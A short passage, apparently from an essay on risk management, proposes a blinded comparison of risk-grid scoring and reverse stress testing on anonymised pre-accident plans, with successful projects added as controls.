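A direct comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take the plans that organisations had before several little-known accidents and remove the names. Some teams would score the risks on a grid, some would run a reverse stress test, and some would do both. Each team would divide an imaginary budget of the same size among possible safeguards. The researchers could then compare how many of the real causes each team found and how much it spent on measures that would have prevented the accidents. They should also include similar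 projects that went well, because otherwise a method that leads people to expect disaster everywhere would look better than it is.
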